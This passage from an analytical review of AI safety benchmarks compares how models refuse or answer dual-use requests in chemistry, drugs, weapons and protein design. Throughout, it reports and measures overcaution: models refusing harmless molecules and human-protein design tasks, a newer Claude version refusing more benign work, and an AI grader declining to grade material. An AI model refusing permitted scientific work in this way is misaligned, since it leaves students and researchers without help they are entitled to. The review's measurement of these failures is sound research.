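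| OpenSafeIntent's result | 53.2% | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Every answer has a 5% chance of being unsafe | 77.4% | almost 0% | 22.6% |
| Every answer has a 34% chance of being unsafe | 12.5% | 0.5% | 87.0% |
| About 27% of requests are coin tosses and the rest never vary | 53.2% | 21.4% | 25.4% |

The 34% is roughly the share of answers to dual-use prompts that were unsafe, based on the rates Uppaal and colleagues report for each type of answer. If that risk applied equally to every request, 87% of the sets would be mixed. Far fewer were, so the task itself evidently matters a lot, and models handle many tasks the same way regardless of wording.

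The last row is weaker evidence that wording affects the answer. A model that decided by coin toss on about 27% of the requests, and treated the rest the same way every time, would produce the observed result even if phrasing had no effect. It would also give an unsafe answer about 34% of the time. A model with no randomness that reacts strongly to wording on borderline requests could produce the same result. Randomness and sensitivity to wording are probably both present, but the published split doesn't show how large each effect is.

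*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured the random part directly, though with different prompts and weaker models. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026. It used 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, without rewording them. Four models answered each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, using five different random seeds (starting points for the random choices). An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

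| Model | Released | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 12.0% | 18.4% |

All four are small open models, about one and a half to two and a half years old, and the rates for today's leading models could be quite different.

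Answers can flip even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next word. When two words are almost equally probable, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Llama's five responses matched character for character on 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5's matched on only 17.6%.

The judge also labeled identical text inconsistently. For Qwen 2.5, it did this on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five responses matched, so the judge caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for roughly 50 of the 81. For Llama, it did this on only 1 of the 643 prompts with identical responses.

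Safety classifiers, which researchers also use as graders, have a similar weakness. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports tests in which Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, scored different phrasings of the same polite refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were all close to 1, but in individual cases rephrasing changed the score by more than 0.9. A model that refuses every time could therefore appear to switch between refusing and complying.

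The share of prompts that flip also depends on how partial answers are labelled. Across all of Larsen's temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts flipped when partial answers had their own label. That falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. Many of the flips were therefore between a refusal and a partial answer.

At temperature 1, the four models Larsen tested flipped on 19.4% of prompts on average, not far below OpenSafeIntent's 25.4%. The 6-point difference does not isolate the effect of wording. Larsen's prompts were openly harmful, and the models should have refused nearly all of them, whereas dual-use requests are close to the refusal boundary by design. Larsen also used three labels, which allow more flips than the two that Uppaal and colleagues used.

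Newer models still vary by chance. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took harmless prompts that a model had just refused and repeated them unchanged four more times. GPT-5.6 Sol both refused and answered 1.9% of these prompts, compared with 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two AI judges from different companies had to agree on each label, which should remove some grading noise. These percentages cover only prompts that the model had already refused once, so they are not comparable with Larsen's. But the nearly eightfold difference between models means that each model needs its own baseline. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) also found refusals that changed between runs in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*.

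To tell whether wording changes a model's answers, a test should also measure how often the answers change when the wording stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does this for moral questions. It reports that two Claude models gave the same answer to an identical prompt 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, even weeks apart, while a third model did so 85.6% of the time. The wording effects were at least about ten times as large as the change each model showed on repeats, so chance is a poor explanation for them. A similar test of dual-use requests might ask each of five wordings five times, for 25 answers per request. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran each biology prompt five times and also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model.

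### Other tests of rewording

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, measured refusals on 300 requests across ten sensitive topics, with two paraphrases of each request. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 refused either all the wordings or none of them for 87–89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%.

Gondil does not report how often the models change their decisions when the same prompt is repeated, and chance could again produce figures like these. A model that randomly departed from its usual decision 4% of the time would make the same decision on all three wordings for about 88% of requests. At 9%, it would do so for about 75%. GPT-5.2 may therefore be more sensitive to wording than the Claude models, or it may just be more random. The difference matters little to a user who gets an unexplained refusal, but a developer would need a different remedy in each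 case.

Stronger evidence that phrasing matters comes from a subject that involves no dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) describes requests for local businesses and professionals in several standard wordings. Models never refused the wording that asked for a list, but they refused two others, which asked for advice or for someone trustworthy, 64–84% of the time when the user wanted a doctor or a nursing home. Chance would affect all the wordings about equally, so it can't explain a gap this large. However, the wordings don't mean exactly the same thing. Asking for someone trustworthy invites the model to vouch for a person, and a developer might reasonably want more caution there.

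Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how consistent their refusals are. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 harmless prompts made by rewording 2,000 originals. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the researchers' measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

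The hundredfold contrast needs some caution. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They calculated a score from differences in how the model processed the text, and called the contradiction severe if the score reached 0.75. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. This modest difference looks enormous because Mistral's average is just below the cut-off. The score also doesn't count how many refused prompts had a paraphrase that the model answered, which is what a user would want to know. Still, a refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model treats similar requests alike.

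*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) says in its abstract that response consistency fell from 85% with a single prompt to 65% with five variations, but the body of the paper describes a different experiment. Noever and McKee swapped the verb in an instruction, for instance "describe" for "explain", and gave a small Mistral model one, three or five versions at the same time. The "success rate" they recorded fell as the number of versions rose. Because the model saw the versions together, this result is evidence about how it handles a repetitive prompt and can't show whether it would answer one version and refuse another.

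*Forbidden Science* is more useful as a record of how much models disagreed at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of its questions, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 10%, and Mistral tried to answer everything. Of the 512 prompts, 86% concerned controlled substances, so this comparison covers much less of science than the title suggests.

### The same question in another language

Translating a prompt also rewords it without changing its meaning. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful prompts in both English and Somali. The models refused 83–100% of the English prompts but 5–60% of the Somali ones.

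Most of this gap had little to do with safety, because three of the models could barely write Somali. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 93 Somali prompts, but 81 of its responses to them were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya 23 8B refused far less in Somali than in English, but complied with only 4 harmful prompts in Somali, compared with 17 in English. When Dahir tried 50 harmless Somali prompts, Aya refused 34% of them and Llama stayed on topic for only 6%. A Somali-speaking student would therefore get worse service from these models, but would seldom get a usable dangerous answer.

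Refusal rates can differ between languages, but the results show no general rule, such as English always getting more refusals. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of requests that would shift power between people or groups, found that different models favoured different languages. Its review of earlier work mentions one model that refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili. The review also describes a test in which five models translated criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two models refused often, and their refusal rates differed across the four languages, even though all four are widely used.

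### Are these the least consistent fields?

Models are less consistent in answering reworded questions on some ordinary subjects than on hazardous substances or weapons. The evidence that models are especially inconsistent is stronger for hazardous substances than for weapons.

OpenSafeIntent compares fields using the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each request, but not the paraphrases. It counts each set of three versions as safe only if the model answers all three safely, which is a stricter test than average safety. If a model answers 90% of prompts safely, up to 90% of its sets could be safe when the failures fall in the same few sets, but only 70% would be when each failure falls in a different set. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered more complete sets safely.

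On this test, the two weakest of the seven fields were privacy and hazardous substances, which include poisons, toxic chemicals and biological agents. Physical harm and weapons was one of the two strongest, along with hate and harassment. Attacks on computer systems came somewhere in the middle. Each field has only about 16 of the 115 sets on average, so a few unusual requests could change the order.

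The type of help requested also made a difference. Models were safest across complete sets when the user asked for a plan or procedure, and noticeably less safe when the user wanted an explanation or help with a problem. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations can reveal how something works or fails without looking like instructions. This is a problem for teaching, because students usually want explanations.

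Larsen's repeated prompts give a different ranking. Llama 3.1 8B was least stable on copyright, where 89% of prompts failed to get the same label in at least 16 of 20 runs. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, and only 15 prompts were about self-harm. Still, the pattern makes sense, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not encourage self-harm, but people disagree about how much of a song it may quote. If unclear rules make a model's answers vary, its answers on dual-use science should be fairly unstable too, because experts disagree about where the limits are.

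Gondil found some signs that models refuse inconsistently on weapons. Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation, and names weapons as the hardest topic to predict. But GPT-5.2 predicted its refusals less accurately on hate speech (82.2% correct) and fraud (84.4%) than the 85.6–91.9% Gondil reports for weapons. Poor predictions also don't necessarily mean that a model is inconsistent, since it could make the same wrong prediction every time.

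Anonto and colleagues' data point the other way. Mistral 7B refused risky-looking prompts more often than safe-looking paraphrases, but its refusals of the risky-looking ones contradicted its other decisions less often (28% against 59%). These percentages come from about 18 and 32 refusals, so they are weak evidence. The gaps Dahir found between English and Somali were also unremarkable in these fields, averaging 73 percentage points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts and 70 for cybersecurity, compared with 80 for privacy and 53 for misinformation.

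Models differ widely in how often they decline prompts about weapons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 12 models, running four of them both with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the model, between 38% and 100% of the prompts about weapons capable of mass harm were declined. Only defamation had a wider range, from 17% to 100%, while specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, had a slightly narrower one, from 20% to 80%. Every model declined at least 85% of the prompts about violent crime.

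The weapons category had only about ten prompts, so one different decision moves a model's figure by around 10 points. Li and colleagues also left out requests that a company's filter had blocked before the model could reply. If those were the most alarming requests, users would find some models less willing to help with weapons than the figures suggest. For prompts that combine pictures and text, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports the strongest refusals for child sexual exploitation and self-harm, and weapons do not stand out.

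Refusal rates can differ between chemistry and biology even within one company's models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined requests on which models from several developers disagreed sharply. All the models refused more on sensitive topics than on others. OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals on chemical risks, while Claude 4 Opus refused much more on biology. The paper attributes Claude's biology refusals to the safety classifiers around the model, which Anthropic had aimed at that field.

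## How do models treat chemistry, drugs and weapons?

Some models refuse nearly every request to make a chemical, including harmless ones, while others try to help with almost anything. Most fall between these extremes, and they differ in which substances they restrict.

The most detailed comparison comes from onepot AI, a company that automates making small molecules. In August 2026 it published *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), a set of chemistry tests. One of them, SynthRefusal, measures whether a model refuses when asked how to make a particular molecule.

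### Requests to make a molecule

The main part of SynthRefusal covers 282 molecules: 50 harmless ones, 50 that sports authorities ban, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 drugs in Schedules I to IV of US drug law, and 50 chemical warfare agents. Wang and colleagues wrote nearly all of them as a common name, a registry number, and two codes that spell out the structure. They sent the requests to 11 models and ran all but one at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

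The table gives the percentage of requests that six of the models refused at high effort, averaged over the four notations.

| Model | Harmless | Banned in sport | Poisons | Explosives | Scheduled drugs | Chemical warfare agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39 | 73 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 42 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
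| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 16 | 70 | 80 | 66 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 54 | 80 | 84 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 40 | 22 | 66 |

Refusal rates ranged from almost nothing for DeepSeek V4 Flash to almost everything for Meta's Muse Spark. *Forbidden Science*, whose prompts were mostly about controlled substances, had found a similarly wide spread among older models. Some of the spread is deliberate. GPT-Rosalind, a restricted OpenAI model with lowered safeguards, refused requests about 16% of the controlled substances at high effort, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5.

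Most models were strictest about chemical weapons and explosives and least strict about substances banned in sport, which makes sense if they are responding to the size of the possible harm. The sports category is a problem for the test because sports authorities ban many ordinary medicines, such as diuretics, that a chemist might reasonably expect help with. SynthRefusal counts any answer about these substances as a failure, so it judges models by a topic-based policy. Without the sports category, GPT-5.5's average refusal rate for controlled substances rises from 85% to about 96%.

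### The alignment index

A ranking by refusal rate alone would put Muse Spark first, even though it is nearly useless to a chemist. Wang and colleagues therefore combine two rates in an "alignment index". If *c* is the share of harmless requests that a model answers, and *q* is its average refusal rate across the five controlled categories, the index is

*A* = √(*c* × *q*).

A model that refuses 95% of harmless molecules has *c* = 0.05. Even if it refuses every controlled substance, so that *q* = 1, its index is only √0.05, or about 22%. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 52.5%. Muse Spark scores about 23%. A model that answers everything has *q* = 0 and scores zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash comes close to this.

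The index still gives higher scores than Youden's J. A model that refused half of all requests at random would have *c* = *q* = 0.5, which gives an index of 50% but a J of zero. A score below 50% is therefore no evidence that a model can tell harmless molecules from dangerous ones.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 85%, and Fable 5 was close behind at about 84%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 75%. The two leaders got there in different ways. Fable 5 refused more controlled substances, but it also refused many more harmless ones, and a student or working chemist would notice the difference at once. (The index can't be recalculated from the table, because it uses only one of the four notations and averages the three effort levels.)

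The index also leaves out partial answers, in which a model reveals some relevant chemistry before it refuses or the provider's safety system cuts it off. This makes some models look more helpful than they are. At low effort, GPT-5.5 refused only 3% of harmless requests outright, but another 21% of its responses were partial. If those count as failures, it failed on about 23% of harmless requests, and Fable 5 failed on about half. The omission can also make a model look safer than it is. At high effort, 43% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses about poisons revealed some chemistry before they stopped.

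### Do models recognise unfamiliar drugs?

Designer drugs are usually structurally modified versions of controlled drugs, often made to get around a legal list. Wang and colleagues took 201 of these compounds, in 11 classes, from a list on Wikipedia. They then recalculated the index using refusals of designer drugs instead of refusals of controlled substances.

GPT-5.5's score fell from about 85% on controlled substances to 67% on designer drugs, while Fable 5's fell from about 84% to 80%. Each model's record on harmless molecules is the same in both calculations, so the whole change comes from its average refusal rate, *q*. Because the score is a square root, *q* fell by a larger percentage than the score did. For GPT-5.5, (67/85)² is about 0.62, so its average refusal rate was about 38% lower for designer drugs. For Fable 5, it was about 9% lower.

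Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 does well on established substances mainly because it recognises them. A chemist who understands why a drug is dangerous would expect a closely related compound to be dangerous too. The models' refusals also varied a lot between classes of substance. At high effort, Fable 5 refused every peptide (a short chain of the building blocks of proteins), while GPT-5.5 refused none. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned to associate refusal with particular categories and structures rather than applying a general notion of chemical risk.

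This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. One is that the designer drugs are less dangerous as a group. Fifty of the 201 are supposed enhancers that are not scheduled, including peptides, "smart drugs" and relatives of Viagra. A model that judges risk well would probably refuse fewer of these. At high effort, GPT-5.5 refused an average of 56% across all 11 classes, and 69% across the eight that are mostly relatives of controlled drugs. Leaving out the other three classes therefore closes roughly a third of the gap with scheduled drugs, of which it refused 97%. This estimate is rough because each class has only 11 to 20 molecules, and because the 97% is an average over four notations, while the designer drugs appeared in only one.

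A model might also understand risk but not know what a particular compound does to a person. Wang and colleagues excluded answers in which a model failed to identify the molecule or described a different one, but a model can read a structure correctly without knowing the compound's effects. It would then treat an obscure stimulant like any other molecule, as a chemist with no training in pharmacology might.

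A third possibility is that some refusals came from safety classifiers around the models. Wang and colleagues used each provider's default settings and recorded only the outcome, so their results don't distinguish these refusals from the model's own. Fable 5's refusals on peptides seem to come from a biology classifier, and most of its refusals on the same authors' routine questions about molecular properties also concerned biological molecules. Wang and colleagues consulted the Wikipedia list on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so the results may reflect a filter that has since changed. If a filter caused the peptide refusals, the contrast between the models is little evidence of what either one understands.

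A filter could also explain GPT-5.5's fall if it works from known substances, because it would catch a familiar drug more reliably than a new relative of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, describes "narrow, topically-focused filters" for chemical and biological weapons in xAI's Grok 4. If a filter is the cause, Wang and colleagues would be right that refusals depend on learned or listed associations, but wrong to look for them only in the model. Testing the models without their filters would help to settle this, though outside researchers can rarely do so.

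### Legal status, reasoning effort and notation

Some models' refusals closely follow the order of the US drug schedules, where Schedule I has the tightest controls. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 87% of Schedule I drugs but only 21% of those in Schedule IV, while Opus 5 refused 38% of Schedule I and none of Schedule IV. GPT-5.5 refused more than 90% in every schedule. Fable 5 refused everything in the first three schedules and about 81% of Schedule IV.

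Gemini's gradient could mean that the model takes each drug's danger into account, or equally that Schedule I drugs appear more often in texts about crime, so the model associates them more strongly with refusal. The four schedules also include only 50 drugs in total, so a few molecules can change these percentages a lot.

More reasoning usually led to more refusals. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate by about 14 percentage points on the controlled substances and 17 on the designer drugs. Opus 5's rate rose by 11 and 14 points, and Fable 5's by 5 or 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by about 7 points on both sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol's hardly changed on the controlled substances.

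GPT-5.5's increase fits the idea that it has to identify an unfamiliar molecule before it can decide whether to help. The increase is also evidence against a simple filter being the whole explanation, because a filter that read only the user's request would block the same requests at every effort level. A filter that also read the model's reasoning or answer might block different requests at different levels.

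Refusal rates also depend on how a molecule is written. At high effort, changing the notation moved the average refusal rate across models by 7 to 15 points for some classes. The direction depended on the class and the model, so models did not consistently treat any one notation as more suspicious. All four notations identify the same molecule, so these changes resemble paraphrase flips. Wang and colleagues do not report how much refusal rates vary when the same prompt is repeated. But each average covers 11 models and, in most classes, 50 molecules, so most of the random variation should cancel out. Chance could explain more of the difference for a single model and class.

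This is a problem for legitimate chemists as well as for safety. Databases, suppliers and textbooks identify substances in different ways, and a student who copies an identifier from one of them has no reason to expect it to affect the answer.

### Dangerous requests in six sciences

SynthRefusal uses the same kind of question for many substances. SOSBench, the test Jiang and colleagues built from official lists of hazards, covers a wider range of requests. It has 500 prompts in each of six subjects. More than a third are requests to write something that would support misuse, about a quarter are for instructions, and hardly any are for a plain fact.

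Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini produce variations on their first prompts. They tried these on three small, weakly protected models and favoured terms and wordings that drew unsafe answers. This selection removes prompts that would test nothing, but probably makes the failure rates higher than they would be for dangerous requests in general.

GPT-5 judged whether each response broke a written policy, and it matched human labels about 85% of the time. The table shows the share of responses that broke the policy, along with an average across all 26 models and settings calculated from the published results.

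| Subject | Examples of hazards | Average of all 26 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | Illicit drugs | 68% | 42% | 11% |
| Medicine | Dangerous medical procedures | 55% | 33% | 13% |
| Biology | Pathogens and toxins | 46% | 11% | 6% |
| Psychology | Coercion and manipulation | 46% | 14% | 7% |
| Physics | Radioactive materials, nuclear weapons | 44% | 10% | 11% |
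| Chemistry | Explosives | 42% | 12% | 16% |

Pharmacology was the worst subject for 24 of the 26 models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier safety tests covered it less, so developers had less reason to improve. Developers may also tolerate more risk with drugs than with pathogens, because one bad answer is likely to hurt fewer people. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because a minor breach counts as much as a serious one.

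The pharmacology result seems to conflict with SynthRefusal, where GPT-5.5 refused nearly all requests about scheduled drugs. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, but the type of request probably matters too. A model could refuse to explain how to make a drug and still write a misleading advertisement for it.

Overall, the share of responses that broke the policy ranged from 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning to 87.8% for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The share was 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1 itself and 50.3% for GPT-4.1. Models that specialise in science were no safer. ChemDFM, a chemistry model, broke the policy in 59% of its responses, and BioMistral, a biology model, did so in 92%.

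Extra reasoning had mixed effects here too. Grok-3-mini's rate rose from 74% to 86% when it reasoned for longer, while o4-mini's fell by about one percentage point. Grok-3-mini shows its reasoning to the user, and the judge counted that text as part of the response. A model can therefore fail by working through dangerous details before refusing.

These results are now old, since the newest model on the Jiang and colleagues results page is GPT-5, from August 2025. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, has used the chemistry prompts in its own monitoring. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from late 2025, reports that 30% of the models it tested refused more than 80% of these prompts, while 25% refused fewer than 40%. Refusal rates had barely improved in a year. Concordia launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July 2026, according to the newsletter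 AI Safety in China.

Every prompt in SOSBench is dangerous, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. SynthRefusal includes harmless molecules, but its questions are all about how to make them. Neither test covers a harmless question about a dangerous substance, such as the pharmacology student's question about nerve agents.

### Explosives, nuclear questions and firearms

Explosives seem to be among the best-protected subjects in chemistry. They drew some of the highest refusal rates in SynthRefusal, and SOSBench's chemistry prompts, which are largely about explosives, had the lowest average failure rate of its six subjects. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article, describes a pilot study in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, compared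 with 57% of all requests. The article suggests that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

A test needs harmless questions as well as harmful ones on the same subject to show how models treat a mining engineer or someone who runs firework displays. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 500 harmful prompts about national security and public safety, and also measured how often they refused harmless requests. Overrefusal scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, ran from 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 to 21.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both models are now well out of date.

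A larger successor, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. It has 1,235 pairs in English and Korean, some new and some adapted from FORTRESS, and 389 of them concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Some models refused the harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, so a Korean engineer may get less help than an American one with the same question. That figure covers harmless prompts on all subjects, so it doesn't show whether the problem is worse for explosives or nuclear subjects.

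Lee and colleagues also found that these weapons were the hardest subject to grade automatically. They compared AI graders with human experts on a scale where 1 means no missed harms and no false alarms. The best grader scored 0.81 on these weapons and 0.89 on political violence. Small differences between models on weapons questions are therefore less reliable than similar differences on other subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single grader overall, but it refused to grade 23% of the material, so overrefusal can also get in the way of measuring safety.

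There is less evidence about nuclear questions. SOSBench's physics prompts mix radioactive materials and nuclear weapons with other technologies, such as devices that damage electronics with a burst of radiation. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports that direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time across ten commercial models, but that figure combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could easily hide differences between them, because developers don't always use the same safeguards for each. The Future of Life Institute notes that Grok 4 had filters for chemical and biological weapons but relied on its system prompt for radiological and nuclear ones.

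Harmless nuclear questions are common in teaching. A physics student has to learn what enrichment is and why a power reactor can't explode like a bomb, and both explanations use weapons vocabulary. A useful test would report refusals of such questions separately.

The evidence is thinnest for firearms, which tests tend to put into broader categories. SynthRefusal covers only molecules, SOSBench sorts its prompts by scientific field, and OpenSafeIntent combines weapons with physical harm. A model that refused every question about guns could score about the same as one that refused only requests for untraceable guns. Correct refusals are also harder to define for firearms, because a modification that is legal for a sport shooter in one country may be a crime in another. Questions often omit the user's location, so a test would have to specify it to determine whether a refusal was a mistake.

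## How do models treat requests from biology research?

Most models answer nearly every harmless question about biology, but several leading ones often refuse to help design a protein, even when the work involves only human biology. Overrefusal looks serious in RefusalBench, a 2026 test made up of protein-design tasks, but rare in BioTIER, a SecureBio test from the same year made up mostly of requests for information.

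### The same task with safer and riskier targets

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench from 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but the targets differ in risk. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that needs the second-highest level of laboratory containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use target is a known toxin, or comes from a select agent or an organism that needs the highest level of containment. In one set, the targets are a human protein that several cancer drugs block, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin that causes food poisoning.

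In May 2026, the researchers gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. AI judges classified each response as a refusal or not, and each judge came from a company with no stake in the model it graded. The table shows the refusal rate for seven of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 0.038 |
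| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 90.9 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 75.0 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

Kimi refused almost everything, and Llama refused one request out of 705.

The prompts in a set also differ in a few other ways. Weidener and colleagues looked for technical words that appeared at only one level of risk and found none. But in the example they publish, the three versions name different software and ask for different binding strengths, and the dual-use version describes its target as a select agent. A model could therefore do well by reacting to that label, without using any knowledge of the toxin. Weidener and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out that models are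 responding to keywords.

### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A model's overall refusal rate counts refusals of dangerous and harmless requests alike. Youden's J subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on dangerous ones. J is 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234 for Opus 4.7, 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671 for Opus 4.5, and 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787 for Grok 4.20. Of the 19 models, Opus 4.7 ranks second by overall refusal rate but seventh by J, while Grok 4.20 rises from seventh to first.

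The change between versions of Opus shows how this happens. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, making different decisions in only 6 of 703 matched pairs of responses. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differed in 113 pairs, and Opus 4.7 was the one that refused in 112 of them. Chance can't explain a shift that large and one-sided. Based on the majority of five responses, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate was 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, and its J was about two-thirds lower.

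Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, and for a scientist working on human proteins it clearly was one. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so RefusalBench could not show an improvement on those prompts. If Anthropic tightened its safeguards to catch better-disguised requests, this test would show the increase in refusals of legitimate requests but not whether the model caught more of the disguised ones.

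Weidener and colleagues' project site has since added Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and all the dual-use ones, for a J of 0.43. That score is better than Opus 4.7's but well below Opus 4.5's. Two of the three AI judges had changed by then, so the grading could account for a small part of the difference. The site does not cover Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's Astra.

J ignores the borderline prompts, so a model could refuse all of them without lowering its score. It also treats answering a dual-use prompt and refusing a benign one as equally bad. Grok answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.5 answered none but refused 29.9 percentage points more of the benign ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, Opus 4.5 is the better model for anyone who thinks answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one (0.299 ÷ 0.183),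 as most people probably do. But if benign prompts are 100 times as common, answering a dual-use prompt has to be more than about 163 times as bad for Opus 4.5 to be the better model, so Grok looks much better again.

### The kind of task matters as well as the target

Before testing the models, Weidener and colleagues ranked eight kinds of task by how directly someone could act on the result. Claude's refusals broadly followed this ranking, even when the target was a human protein. Together, the four Claude models tested refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 34% about designing a binder, 84% about designing an enzyme and 100% about making a protein more stable, though the last figure comes from only three prompts. Some tasks in the middle of the ranking were out of order, and the published percentages give a rank correlation of 0.88, not the 0.976 the paper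 reports.

This pattern looks like only half of an uplift-based policy. Claude, or a filter around it, evidently responded to how usable an answer would be, even when there was little reason to worry about harm.

For borderline targets, the Claude models refused every request in seven of the eight task categories. In the eighth, writing scripts to process biological data, they refused 35%. The refused requests included the one about the tuberculosis protein, which laboratories already use in blood tests for the disease.

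GPT-5.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Across all three risk levels, it refused 97% of scripting requests but only 57% of structure-prediction requests. A biologist who switched from Claude to GPT-5.5 to avoid refusals might therefore get more of them, depending on the work.

GPT-5.5 also refused benign prompts slightly more often than borderline ones (57.9% against 51.9%), which Weidener and colleagues trace to four kinds of design task. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points even if every response counts as independent. But Opus 4.5's refusals nearly tripled from benign to borderline prompts, so whether a protein came from a human or a dangerous microbe had at most a small effect on GPT-5.5's refusals.

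Refusals do more damage when a model runs a whole project, because a single one can stop the work. Suppose a project with a human target needs a structure prediction, a new protein and a new sequence. At Claude's average rates for benign prompts, the chance that it refuses none of the three is 0.899 × 0.608 × 0.517, or about 28%. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the refusals are independent, and they probably aren't. Weidener and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task they received.

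### System prompts change some models and barely affect others

In the main test, every model had the same short system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant for computational biology. Weidener and colleagues then tried four alternatives on 36 of the test's prompts with five models. One used no system prompt. Another described the model as a senior researcher who uses judgement about dual-use risks, a third described the user as a credentialed scientist, and the fourth told the model to refuse when in doubt.

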